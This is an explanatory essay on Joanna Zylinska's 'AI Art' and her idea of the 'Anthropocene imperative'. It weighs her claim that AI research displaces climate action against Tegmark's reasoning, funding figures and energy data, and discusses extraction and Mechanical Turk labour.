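# Joanna Zylinska's "AI Art" (2020): Artificial Intelligence and the Anthropocene Imperative

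## What is the "Anthropocene imperative", and where did the idea come from?

The media philosopher and artist Joanna Zylinska coined the phrase "Anthropocene imperative" as a second meaning for the letters AI, alongside artificial intelligence. The Anthropocene is a proposed geological epoch in which human activity leaves a lasting mark on the Earth, and many writers use the word more loosely for the planetary crisis that humans have caused. The imperative is a call to humans to respond to the planet's crises of life while there is still time. In *AI Art*, Zylinska (2020) argued that the people who build and fund artificial intelligence were failing to heed this call.

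Zylinska taught at Goldsmiths, University of London, when she wrote the book. In 2021 she moved to King's College London, where she is Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice. According to her staff profile there, *Joanna Zylinska*, she has written nine books on philosophy, technology and art, and combines writing with image-making and curating.

### The book and its third chapter

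*AI Art* is mostly about art. Zylinska describes its structure as "funnel-like". It starts with broad chapters on the concept of intelligence and the ethics of AI, then narrows to machine creativity, robot painters and art made with neural networks. The narrowest part describes her own project, for which she hired a hundred workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small digital tasks, to photograph the view from a window. The book then widens again to the future of art. Chapter 3, "Why Now? AI as the Anthropocene Imperative", comes just before the book narrows. The eight-page chapter aims to explain why AI returned to prominence when it did.

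By then Zylinska has described the stories she objects to. In chapter 1 she discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about an AI system far more capable than humans across nearly all fields. Bostrom expects an "intelligence explosion" in which machines would quickly surpass humans. In chapter 2 she discusses the cosmologist Max Tegmark and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both men worry about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Tegmark hopes for alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. Zylinska replies that humans have failed for centuries to align their goals with one another, even on the value of life. Her reply is a good challenge to anyone who treats "human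 values" as a single set, but it leaves open how dangerous a machine would be if it served nobody's values.

Her more basic objection is that these stories of machines that save or destroy "us" presuppose a self-enclosed human who existed first and met technology later. She denies that such a human ever existed. In the interview *We Have Always Been Artificially Intelligent* (Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann, 2021), she traced her own view to the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's concept of "originary technicity", which builds on the work of Gilbert Simondon. According to this account, humans became human through flint tools, fire, clothing and language. Their capacities for thought and feeling developed together with these techniques, so intelligence has always been partly artificial.

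Zylinska's belief in human kinship with technology makes it hard to reject AI as an alien intrusion, and she doesn't. She told Celis and Ortuzar Kuntsmann that the book came "from a place of fascination". But she distrusts the claims that companies and commentators make for AI, and she wants to ask whose lives a particular system improves and whom it overlooks. She accepts that kinship with technology in general does not make every machine benign. It undermines the idea of an eternal war between humans and machines, but it has no bearing on whether a given system is safe.

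### The Anthropocene and the geologists' vote

The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer proposed the Anthropocene as a new epoch in 2000 (Sidik, 2025, *Anthropocene deserves official recognition, some experts maintain*). They argued that humans had changed the planet so much that the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago at the end of the last ice age, was over.

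The start date of the new epoch was harder to settle. In *The End of Man* (2018), Zylinska listed three candidates: the beginnings of agriculture, the Industrial Revolution, and the "great acceleration" of population and energy use after 1945. Some thinkers prefer the colonisation of the Americas. Choosing a date also means judging who is responsible, which would be a large part of humanity if the epoch began with early farming, but a few industrial countries if it began in the steam age.

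Critics object that "Anthropocene", from the Greek *anthropos* ("human being"), spreads the blame evenly over a species whose members did very unequal amounts of the damage. The rival names reflect this worry. *What the Anthropocene rejection reveals about scientific cultures* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains that "Capitalocene" emphasizes economic systems, while "Plantationocene" emphasizes colonial agriculture and slavery. Zylinska adds an objection about gender. When the scientists' working group on the Anthropocene first met, in Berlin in 2014, its website listed 29 members, one of whom was a woman, and a *Guardian* journalist suggested the name "Manthropocene". Zylinska is less troubled by this imbalance than by the story of a single heroic Man who wrecks the planet and then rises above the mess to repair it. She still uses the term "Anthropocene" despite these objections.

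Geologists have since refused the Anthropocene a place on their official timescale. The working group had proposed that it began in 1952, with plutonium from nuclear weapons tests as the marker and the sediments of Crawford Lake in Canada as the reference site. In March 2024 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which oversees the most recent stretch of geological time, rejected the proposal by 12 votes to four with two abstentions, The New York Times reported. The rules for a new epoch require a change that is visible in rock worldwide and happened everywhere at the same time. One committee member, Mike Walker, objected that human impact "goes much deeper into geological time" than the 1950s. Several opponents prefer to call the Anthropocene an "event", which could begin at different times in different places.

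The International Union of Geological Sciences (2024) approved the rejection on 20 March and added that the term would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". Several scientists involved in the proposal argued in 2025 that it deserved another chance. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew report *הקרב על האנתרופוקן מתחדש*, writes that four researchers called in October 2026 for an independent review of the vote and the release of unpublished documents about it. Scientists who took part in the decision say they followed the rules, and the rejection still stands.

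The vote changes little in Zylinska's argument. In chapter 3 she introduces the Anthropocene as a new geological epoch, a proposal that has since failed, but her reasoning does not depend on a layer of plutonium marking the epoch's start. The geologists rejected a formal unit of time, and there is separate evidence for the warming, the extinctions and the depletion of resources. In *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene*, Zylinska (2014) had already said that she used the term mainly as an "ethical pointer" and only secondarily as a scientific description. The opponents' case even suits her in one respect, because an uneven process with many beginnings fits her doubts about a uniform humanity better than a single date does.

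Zylinska can no longer present the imperative as following from an official geological finding, and she probably wouldn't want to. In *The End of Man* she criticised humanities scholars who brought back an undivided "humanity" because scientists had told them that the planet was in danger.

### From *The End of Man* to a second AI

*The End of Man* is a short, deliberately ironic book about what the theologian Catherine Keller calls the "apocalypse habit", the tendency to tell a crisis as a story of final ruin and rescue. Zylinska argues that writers on the Anthropocene have taken from the Book of Revelation both the image of a blackened sun and the promise that salvation will arrive from somewhere else. She finds two secular versions of that promise.

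One version is an upgrade of the human being, which Zylinska calls "Project Man 2.0". Her examples include the journalist Mark Lynas, who proposes that humans use science to manage the planet as a "god species" without giving up economic growth, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who describes investors' efforts to "solve" death as though it were a technical glitch. AI is also part of this version, since it might allow the mind to outgrow the body. The other version is leaving Earth. In September 2016 Elon Musk told a congress in Guadalajara that humanity could stay on Earth and eventually die out, or could become "a multi-planetary species". He wanted a colony of a million people on Mars within forty to a hundred years, with the first voyages in 2022.

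Zylinska objects that Musk's plan and Lynas's programme both leave the damaged world as it is and offer an escape to those who can pay. That describes Musk's plan better than it describes Lynas's programme, which calls for nuclear power and planetary management here on Earth. One could call the programme complacent about growth, but it is an attempt to deal with climate change. By grouping the two together, Zylinska overstates how well Lynas fits her pattern.

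She responds to both escapes with a "feminist counterapocalypse". She takes the word from Keller, for whom a counter-apocalypse imitates the solemn tone of apocalypse in order to interrupt it, but her argument draws more on the anthropologist Anna Lowenhaupt Tsing. Tsing followed the trade in matsutake, a mushroom prized in Japan, to the forests of Oregon, where the pickers, many of them immigrants from Southeast Asia, live without steady employment or any promise of stability. She calls this condition precarity and treats it as the normal state of the present rather than an exception. Zylinska likewise starts from the premise that many people already live among the ruins that others foresee, and survive by depending on one another and on other species. The "end of man" in her title then means the end of the White Christian Man as the main character of history, though she adds that a reign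 of women would not guarantee anything better. She takes from Tsing the hope for worlds that are "good enough" and always under revision.

She has kept to this position. In *Interview with Benedetta Milani*, Zylinska (2026) said that a feminist counterapocalypse would begin by refusing the fantasy that existence could be taken out of time, and would treat ageing and vulnerability as conditions people share. She also said that talk of apocalypse has given way to talk of "collapse", which sounds more sober but can close off political choices just as firmly.

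In *The End of Man, One More Time*, a post published on the University of Minnesota Press blog on 18 April 2018 to accompany the 2018 book, Zylinska wrote that, for her, AI also stood for the Anthropocene imperative. She defined the term in nearly the same words she used two years later in *AI Art*. She began with film and television, citing *Altered Carbon*, *Humans* and *Blade Runner 2049*. The return of androids and cyborgs to the screen, fuelled by Silicon Valley's renewed interest in AI, looked to her like an unacknowledged response to climate change, dwindling resources and extinction.

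In chapter 3 of *AI Art*, Zylinska drops the androids from that sentence and presents the renewed interest of researchers and investors in AI as a response to the planetary crisis. This is a much bolder claim because it is about why an industry spends its money and effort as it does. Readers can reasonably ask for evidence of that, while a critic can interpret a film as a symptom of its time without knowing what its makers had in mind.

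Zylinska's attitude to the call itself also changed. In *The End of Man*, she treated the order to "humanity as such" to act quickly, "while there is still time", as part of the story she was criticising. In the blog post, she issued a similar order in her own name, ending with the same words. She saw the difficulty, because she immediately added that the call "also involves challenging the supposed uniformity of this human". The definition in chapter 3 omits this qualification, although later in the chapter she objects to the "strangely unified 'we'" in warnings about AI.

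### A diagnosis, a duty and a standard

Zylinska uses the idea in three ways without distinguishing them. It is a diagnosis when she explains the AI boom as an indirect response to planetary crisis and goes on to charge that AI research looks like a "displacement activity". It is a duty when she says that humans must respond. It is also a standard when she judges people by it, finding that Silicon Valley ["fails spectacularly"](Zylinska) and that artists could do better.

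A reader can accept one of these uses and reject another. The diagnosis is a claim about causes, and someone who thinks faster chips and larger data sets brought AI back could reject it entirely and still accept the duty. One could also accept the duty but doubt the standard, since a general obligation on humanity does not determine what a laboratory working on machine translation should do about the climate.

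The duty has little specific content. In *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* Zylinska called her ethics "non-normative", meaning that it has no fixed values or rules, but it does ask people to take responsibility for the differences they make to the world. This sets her apart from the planetary managers she dislikes. It also makes the duty hard to apply as a standard, because critics have little basis for calling a response wrong when the right one isn't specified. Zylinska's judgment of Silicon Valley therefore draws on her other convictions, above all her distrust of technical fixes and endless growth.

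The scope of the imperative is also unsettled. In the introduction to *AI Art*, Zylinska says it stands for the need to respond to "the planetary climate crisis". In chapter 3, the call concerns "multiple crises of life", a phrase she uses just after mentioning depletion, scarcity and a crisis of both biological and social life. Under the narrow definition, an AI company could partly meet the imperative by cutting its own or other people's emissions. The broad definition would also cover how the company treats its workers and what it extracts from the earth.

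But the broad definition creates a problem for her. In her 2018 blog post, she counted "the threats to the human species posed by AI" among the eco-political crises her book addressed, alongside climate catastrophe and populism. If those threats are among the crises of life, a researcher who works on them is responding to part of the Anthropocene imperative, and the contrast between the two AIs becomes a dispute about priorities.

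## Why does Zylinska call AI research a displacement activity, and is she right?

In the study of animal behaviour, a displacement activity is something an animal does when it is torn between two urges and acts on neither. A bird that can't decide whether to fight or flee may start to preen. In chapter 3 of *AI Art*, Zylinska applies the term to AI research, which she sees as something people do instead of facing the climate crisis. She is right that Max Tegmark, her main example, put climate damage too far in the future, but she has much less evidence that anyone took up AI to avoid the subject.

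### From Mars to the "displacement activity"

The chapter opens with Zylinska's claim that many Silicon Valley entrepreneurs plan to move to Mars to escape overpopulation, shortages and ecological disaster. She later adds the plan to sit out a catastrophe in a secure bunker in New Zealand. She also remarks that many of the same "visionaries" seem blind to rising seas, although people who make such plans evidently expect trouble. Both can be true, because a person may prepare to survive a disaster without thinking about its causes or the people left behind.

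She then argues that awareness of the Anthropocene has led many AI researchers and investors to want to use AI to "reverse-engineer" extinction, treating it as a technical problem and losing sight of what humans have done to the climate. She grants that intelligent machines may eventually threaten the human species, but objects that robots have come to dominate the field's discussion of extinction.

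Zylinska first cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In a 1965 paper, Good wrote that human survival depended on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1998, writing about himself in the third person, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared humans to lemmings.

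Good's reversal does little to support Zylinska's case. He blamed rivalry between countries and offered no fix, so he is a poor example of someone who treats extinction as an engineering problem. He also wrote the note long before the investment boom she wants to explain.

Zylinska next quotes Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor and science fiction writer, who warned that "the threat landscape going forward is very bad". Out of context this could be about the climate, but Vinge meant only the danger that people will design themselves into extinction with AI, and Zylinska finds that too narrow. But specialists usually warn about what they study, so Vinge's focus on AI isn't evidence that he is avoiding the climate, just as a virologist's warning about pandemics wouldn't be.

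Zylinska sets these fears beside a 2016 report in *The Guardian* on scientists' forecast that rising seas could cut off or flood the Silicon Valley offices of Facebook, Google and Cisco, even if the world reduced its emissions quickly. She links the field's indifference to this kind of flood with its "hydrophobia", her figurative word for wariness of the material side of technology.

Zylinska is careful at first, writing that the "direction, tenor and focus" of AI research make it "look like a displacement activity". She does not accuse the researchers of "any explicit climate change denial". A few lines later she is bolder, writing that most investors see climate change as less urgent than "combatting robots" and that AI researchers "just prefer to turn their eyes away". These later claims are about what people in the field want, so they need different evidence from the first, which describes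 how the field looks to a critic.

### Masculinist solutionism

Zylinska uses the term "masculinist solutionism" to explain how people can accept that the climate is changing and still ignore it. The term comes from her earlier books and describes a gendered engineering outlook that treats planetary crises as technical problems to be fixed. Her examples are nuclear fission, as a replacement for fossil fuels, and geoengineering, or large-scale intervention in the climate, in which she includes putting carbon into the soil and deflecting sunlight with mirrors in space. She objects that such proposals reassure investors that economic growth can continue. In her 2018 blog post, she called the same outlook "macho-techno-apocalypticism", though she added that her own alternative was not anti-technological.

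These examples differ greatly in feasibility. Reactors already supply electricity on a large scale, but nobody has built a mirror in space to cool the planet. The label doesn't help a reader tell a workable proposal from a fantasy. In the chapter, Zylinska also gives no figures on who works in AI or backs these schemes, so the gendered part of her diagnosis depends on her reading of the field's style.

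A deeper problem is that an investor who pays for a reactor to replace a coal plant may, like Lynas, be too attached to growth, but has not turned away from climate change.

### The meeting at Tegmark's house

Zylinska's main example is the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark founded in 2014 with four others, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes its first meeting, held at his house on 15 March 2014 with about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area. They broadly agreed that biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change deserved attention, but that their "first major goal should be to help make AI-safety research mainstream". Zylinska quotes this and gives Tegmark's reason, which was that climate change "might wreak havoc in fifty to two hundred years", whereas many experts expected AI to have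 a greater impact within decades, and perhaps to provide technology for dealing with the climate.

In the book, that reason appears in a footnote to a later passage, where Tegmark calls the discussion of AI's future the most important conversation of our time. Zylinska presents the reason as his justification for the decision at the meeting. This is fair in substance, because he made the connection himself in an interview that Davey (2017) published as *Transcript*. Tegmark said the group thought AI deserved the most attention because it might transform the world "much faster and much more dramatically than for example, climate change".

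Tegmark's case for starting with AI rests on more than dates. He told his interviewer that people learned to handle earlier technologies by making mistakes. They invented fire and then the fire extinguisher, the car and then the seat belt. But a serious mistake with a machine far more capable than humans might leave no chance to correct it. The safety questions are also hard, and if people will need answers in thirty years and finding them takes thirty years, the work has to begin now. In *Life 3.0*, he compares a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which makes sense even if a fire is unlikely, as long as the chance is not negligible.

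He hints at a further argument when he recalls that, before 2014, a handful of independent thinkers did most of the research on AI risk. Climate change already had a UN treaty and thousands of scientists, so thirty people could hope to change AI risk research but could hardly affect work on the climate. On this reading, the founders of a small charity were deciding where they could be useful, not telling the world to put the climate second. Tegmark's footnote comes closer to doing that, since it compares the two in both urgency and impact.

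FLI is also an odd stand-in for the AI industry. Impett, in *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review of *Life 3.0*, describes the AI-safety milieu as made up largely of physicists who popularise science, with "an admixture of wealthy industrialists". Impett thinks the movement did not grow up among worried engineers in machine-learning laboratories. Tegmark remembers that mainstream AI researchers often dismissed talk of risk as scaremongering. So in 2014, the people worrying about superintelligence were mostly not the ones building AI. Zylinska uses a decision by the worriers as evidence about "the majority of investors", but she has no survey or spending figures for those investors.

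### Two Tegmarks

In chapter 2, Zylinska reports Tegmark as claiming that worrying about AGI now would take away from current research, and as believing that engineers will already have a solution when AGI arrives. It is difficult to see why he would make AI safety the first goal of FLI, the institute he founded, if he held those views.

The two chapters are inconsistent, and the error is in chapter 2. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes "techno-skeptics", who think AGI is centuries away, and "digital utopians", who think it may arrive this century and will almost certainly be good. Both tell people not to worry. The remark about distraction comes from a techno-skeptic, the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk could slow the field's progress. Tegmark himself belongs to a third camp, the "beneficial-AI movement", whose members think concern is justified and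 want safety research to start now. In *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he told Pogue that the dangers might be 20, 50 or 100 years away and concluded, "So we should think about it now."

In the interview that Davey published, Tegmark calls the debate over whether people should worry boring, and says he would rather ask what they can do today to improve the chances of a good outcome. His remark that he doesn't tell people whether they should worry might seem to support Zylinska if read without that context.

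The correction removes one of Zylinska's targets, the complacent thinker who trusts that a fix will turn up. Her example in chapter 3 still holds, because Tegmark did put AI ahead of climate change. But the correction also makes his position closer to hers than she acknowledges, since he asks people to act early against a danger whose worst effects lie ahead, as climate campaigners have done for decades.

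Zylinska could more easily accuse Tegmark of solutionism. Tegmark (2017) opens his book with a short story about a secret team whose AI makes it rich and then lets it take over the world. He mentions in a single sentence that, along the way, the AI's inventions slash the cost of renewable energy and media attention returns to the climate. He tells the story to start a discussion and doesn't endorse the team's plan, but climate change appears in it as a problem that clever enough machines can deal with in passing.

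### Motive

Zylinska calls the AI boom a response to the planetary crisis that need not be direct "or even acknowledged". This protects her claim from the objection that investors give other reasons for what they do, but it also means she needs another kind of evidence. Letters or memoirs might show that dread about the climate drew investors to AI. Investment records might show that funding followed climate shocks more closely than technical advances. Psychologists could test whether people reminded of climate change become keener on AI than people who aren't.

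Chapter 3 contains nothing of this kind, and chapter 1 supplies a simpler explanation. Zylinska attributes the recent success of AI there to adjusted expectations, large data sets and "a massive increase in computational power". If the techniques had begun to work, investors needed no hidden motive to fund them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about the claim that talk of extinction drives investment in AI. It proposes that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the faster development then raised concern about extinction.

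Tegmark is in any case a poor example of someone with an unacknowledged motive, because he discusses climate change, compares it with AI and explains why he puts AI first. His reasons may be wrong, but he has considered the problem he is supposed to be avoiding.

### Timing

Zylinska's objection is strongest on timing. Counted from 2017, Tegmark's range puts climate havoc between 2067 and 2217. To him, AI seemed much closer. The median guess among AI researchers at a 2015 FLI conference in Puerto Rico was that machines would reach human level in 2055. Zylinska replied that climate change was already affecting life "here and now", while the threat from AI was still mainly speculation.

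Warming since then has supported her argument. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports that November 2026 was 2.05°C warmer than the 1850–1900 average. It was the first month to reach 2°C of warming in a record that starts in 1940, and it exceeded the previous high, set in December 2023, by 0.27°C.

A single month proves little, because a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raised November's temperature, and the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement refer to warming over decades, as The Korea Herald's *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) explains. Longer averages are better evidence, and the EU's Copernicus service expects the four years from 2023 to 2026 to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026), although 2024 will probably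 remain the warmest single year.

Economic losses are better evidence of havoc than temperatures are. Sub-Saharan Africa produces less than 4 percent of global emissions, yet the Milken Institute's *Strategic Recalibration of Climate Finance* (2026) reports that climate change is already reducing annual GDP growth in the region's countries by 5 to 15 percent through agricultural failures. In Boston in 2017, it was easier to think of the havoc as still to come. The African losses support the premise of Zylinska's feminist counterapocalypse.

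Tegmark could reply that he meant a breakdown on a global scale, which has not happened, but a range that begins in 2067 still leaves out a great deal of earlier harm. The error weakens his argument from urgency but does not affect his points about irreversible mistakes and long lead times. A reader could accept that climate havoc has already begun and still think that thirty people in Boston chose a sensible project.

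### Crowding out

Work on AI could also displace work on the climate without anyone intending it, by using up attention, talent or money. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a related claim, often made by critics of the AI-safety movement, that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI does now, such as reproducing biases. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

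The participants worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk. Headlines about catastrophe made them more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. In a University of Zurich press release, Gilardi said public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

Hoes and Gilardi did not measure concern about the climate, so their result bears on Zylinska's claim only by analogy, and the analogy may not hold. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the finding as part of a general pattern in which one worry about AI does not drive out another. But a person alarmed about AI has an obvious reason to care about other things AI does, and that reason does not extend to carbon emissions. Researchers could test the analogy by showing people the same headlines and then asking them about climate change.

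Even that experiment would reveal little about the researchers and investors Zylinska has in mind, or about the bodies that set priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individual minds but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms, including environmental ones, less visible. This version of Zylinska's charge is more promising because one could check it against budgets and policy documents without guessing at anyone's unconscious fears.

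Measured by funding, the charge looks weak against AI safety research. Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance Snapshot 2026* (2026) puts climate finance at $2.01 trillion in 2024 and, provisionally, $2.06 trillion in 2025. Reliable yearly totals for AI safety research are scarce, but the field started with very little. *Physicist Max Tegmark on the promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence* (Wiggers, 2018) reports that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. If yearly spending on AI safety had since reached a thousand times that amount, it would still equal only about half of one percent of climate finance in 2024.

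Climate finance grew by 6 percent in 2024 and an estimated 2 to 3 percent in 2025, down from 30 percent in 2021. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) points mainly to weaker growth in China and the advanced economies, and suggests that maturing markets and cheaper technology may explain part of the slowdown.

These totals are a crude test, since climate finance pays for things like wind farms, while AI-safety money goes largely to researchers. The two causes are more likely to compete for philanthropists' donations and scientists' careers. Tegmark's own career does not support Zylinska's argument, because AI took the place of cosmology rather than climate work. He told his interviewer that his research at MIT had shifted from the cosmos to the physics of intelligence.

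Zylinska's criticism applies better to the business of building AI than to the small field that tries to make it safe. The business absorbs far more capital, and its use of energy and minerals can worsen the planetary crisis regardless of how its investors feel about the climate.

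## How do extraction and labour enter the argument?

Chapter 3 of *AI Art* contains very little about mining, energy or supply chains, although the AI industry depends on all three. Zylinska mentions depletion and scarcity as general features of the planetary crisis, but she refers to what AI itself takes from the earth and from workers only through a metaphor, which she develops in Chapter 11.

### From hydrophobia to the Amazon Echo

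Zylinska uses hydrophobia as a metaphor for AI research, which she calls "dry" because it imagines intelligence without a body and is wary of the "elemental side of media technology". In a note she refers to John Durham Peters's *The Marvelous Clouds* (2015), a work of media theory about water, earth, fire and air. Peters counts these elements as media because they bind and connect, though people rarely notice them. On this view a computer network includes the rivers that cool it and the rock its metals came from, so picturing it as a weightless "cloud" leaves most of it out.

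In chapter 3, Zylinska uses the idea only to point out the irony of Silicon Valley's flood-prone offices. She returns to it in chapter 11 with the novelist David Foster Wallace's story of two young fish who don't know what water is. For her, the water is the digital technology that people have stopped noticing, and she uses a study of one loudspeaker to show what that technology consists of.

In *Anatomy of an AI System*, Crawford and Joler (2018) follow an Amazon Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, from the mine to the rubbish dump. They begin with a woman who asks Alexa to turn on the hall lights while carrying a sleeping child. They then map the material resources, human labour and data needed for the lights to come on.

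The materials pass through mines, smelters, component makers and assembly plants. Refining one ton of rare earth elements leaves about 75 cubic metres of acidic waste water and a ton of radioactive residue. The labour includes cobalt mining. Amnesty International found that cobalt miners earned about a dollar a day and that some were as young as seven. Crawford and Joler calculate that a child in a Congolese mine would have to work for more than 700,000 years to earn what Amazon's Jeff Bezos made in a day in early 2018. The data comes from the Echo's owner, whose commands Amazon keeps as training material and whose reactions show whether Alexa understood. Crawford and Joler therefore describe the owner as "a consumer, a resource, a worker, and a product". They call the whole pattern "extractivism", a term they take from Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson.

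Crawford and Joler admit that a full accounting is almost impossible. Intel alone needed more than four years to make sure its processors contained no tantalum from the Congo. Their study therefore shows how things connect but doesn't measure how much of each harm is due to AI. Zylinska quotes their claim that Alexa needs resources "many magnitudes greater" than a person would need to flick a switch. The claim compares a single flick with an entire planetary network that also answers millions of other requests, and Crawford and Joler don't work out one request's share of the resources.

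Their lithium example has a similar problem. The Echo plugs into the wall and uses a battery only with a mobile base, and by their own figures one Tesla contains as much lithium as at least 875 phones. Much of the pressure on the Bolivian salt flats they describe comes from electric cars, which are meant to cut emissions.

Zylinska uses the study to interpret *Lauren!*, a performance in which the artist Lauren McCarthy becomes "a human version of Amazon Alexa". With the residents' consent, McCarthy installs cameras, microphones, switches, locks and taps in their home. She then watches them constantly, turns on lights, plays music and advises on whether someone needs a haircut. McCarthy says people expect science fiction, but she mostly does what they could do themselves. Zylinska observes that the loss of privacy starts to feel weird only when a human does the spying.

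McCarthy's performance makes surveillance and service visible, but not mining. Zylinska writes that McCarthy reveals the scale of the resources behind a smart home, but the words she quotes for this are Crawford and Joler's. She then says that McCarthy is "implicitly responding to the Anthropocene imperative". The ecological part of that response comes from Crawford and Joler's study, and pairing it with the performance finally connects the imperative to extraction.

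### A hundred windows

Labour is more prominent in the book than mining because Zylinska made an artwork about it. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside, and Amazon has informally called the service "artificial artificial intelligence". About 50,000 of its workers also helped to build actual artificial intelligence by labelling photographs for ImageNet, the database of 14 million images that became the leading training set for computer vision.

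For *View from the Window* (2018), Zylinska asked a hundred of these workers to photograph the view from the room they were in, or from the nearest one with a window. She banned stock images and old photos, and asked them to make the picture beautiful by their own standards. She arranged the results in pairs in an automated photobook. The workers stay anonymous, but signs, buildings and plants suggest suburbs in the United States, possibly India and maybe Latin America. The title refers to Nicéphore Niépce's view from his country house in the 1820s, often called the first photograph. Niépce's exposure took eight hours, while Zylinska allowed the workers a minute or two.

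Zylinska says that she paid double the US living wage. She paid $35 in total, or 35 cents a picture, which comes to between $10.50 and $21 an hour at one or two minutes a picture. That is roughly double the federal minimum wage of $7.25, which is lower than a living wage.

The hourly rate also leaves out unpaid time, so a worker who was well paid for a minute at the window could easily have earned little over the full hour. Zylinska cites a study led by Kotaro Hara, which she found in a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*. Hara's team analysed 3.8 million tasks performed by 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4 percent earned more than $7.25 an hour. Hara explained that workers spend much of their time looking for tasks, waiting for pages to load and attempting badly explained jobs that they end up returning. The legal minimum wage doesn't protect them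 because they count as independent contractors.

Zylinska also rejected 20 percent of the first submissions because they were stock photos or had broken download links. Mechanical Turk workers normally aren't paid for rejected work, and a broken link isn't always the worker's fault.

Zylinska herself raises the obvious objection that the project uses the cheap labour it sets out to expose. She concedes that she could be seen as validating Amazon's platform and so perpetuating unfair conditions, but replies that these conditions were part of what the work explored. She draws on the art historian Claire Bishop's writing on "delegated performance", in which artists hire people to perform their own social position. Bishop thinks such art can examine contemporary labour without merely reproducing its exploitation. In 2021 Zylinska told Celis and Ortuzar Kunstmann that her "problematic gesture"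 was meant to cast light on the workers and on the wider conditions of labour.

This reply justifies making the work, but it doesn't show that the workers gained anything beyond 35 cents. Zylinska quotes the researcher M. C. Elish, who complained that earlier art of this kind left Mechanical Turk's economics "untouched", but Zylinska's own project leaves them untouched too. She also claims that it "returns agency and pleasure to the workers", yet she quotes none of the hundred workers she could have asked. The photographs give an anonymous workforce a physical location, which a wage table can't do, but viewers learn about the wages from Zylinska's text.

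### Extractivism spreads

In the 2021 interview Zylinska extended the charge to her own profession. She said that art is "always already a form of extractivism", and that the question is how to make it "a little bit more ethical". She meant that artists depend on other people, on machines and on their surroundings, but tend to take the credit alone. This is a fair criticism of the idea of the solitary genius, but it uses "extractivism" very broadly. The term covers both an artist who borrows from a community and a company that buys cobalt from a mine with child workers, so it gives little help in deciding which to stop first.

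Zylinska generalised about labour too. She wrote in the book that "we are all MTurks" in the digital factories of Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. In the interview, given during the pandemic, she said "corona-capitalism" had made everyone a Mechanical Turk for Amazon, Microsoft and Zoom. She is right that academics on casual contracts have insecure work. But her "we" is as strangely unified as the one she dislikes in warnings about AI, and it hides the difference between a professor on a video call and someone earning $2 an hour. She also called in the interview for fair pay and a boundary between work and leisure. These practical demands are more useful because they would help the low-paid worker most.

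In the essay *After AI Art* (2024), Zylinska's argument covers energy as well as labour. She writes that AI brings the exhaustion "of our bodies, minds, or energy resources", and that planetary resources, including human ones, are "being plundered at scale". The exhausted bodies include those of artists who got cramp from taking thousands of pictures to train a model. She also distinguishes the hidden labour that keeps AI running from the creative jobs it is replacing. The essay gives no figures for any of this, so the claim about energy needs testing against other evidence.

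### How much does AI use?

In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before. It expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030. Their share of world electricity consumption in 2025 was about 1.7 percent, based on the total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

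AI accounts for only part of that. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, projects that consumption will triple in AI-optimised data centres by 2030 and rise by 40 percent in conventional ones. These growth rates make it possible to estimate AI's share. If AI-optimised centres used *A* TWh in 2025, conventional ones used 485 − *A*, and the 2030 total gives

3*A* + 1.4 × (485 − *A*) = 950

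so *A* is about 170 TWh, or 0.6 percent of the world's electricity. The estimate is rough, since the inputs are rounded and some AI runs in conventional centres. It also leaves out the energy that goes into making the chips.

BNN Bloomberg's *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centres* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 448 TWh for all data centres, and only ten countries use more. The same quantity can also sound trivial, because it is less than a fiftieth of world electricity use. Growth is more worrying than the present share. World electricity use rose by 3 percent in 2025, or about 830 TWh, and data centres accounted for about 70 TWh of that increase, or roughly a twelfth.

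The growth comes despite rapid gains in efficiency. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year. Crawford and Joler's "small moment of convenience" now takes little electricity, but people and companies also use AI to make videos and run agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

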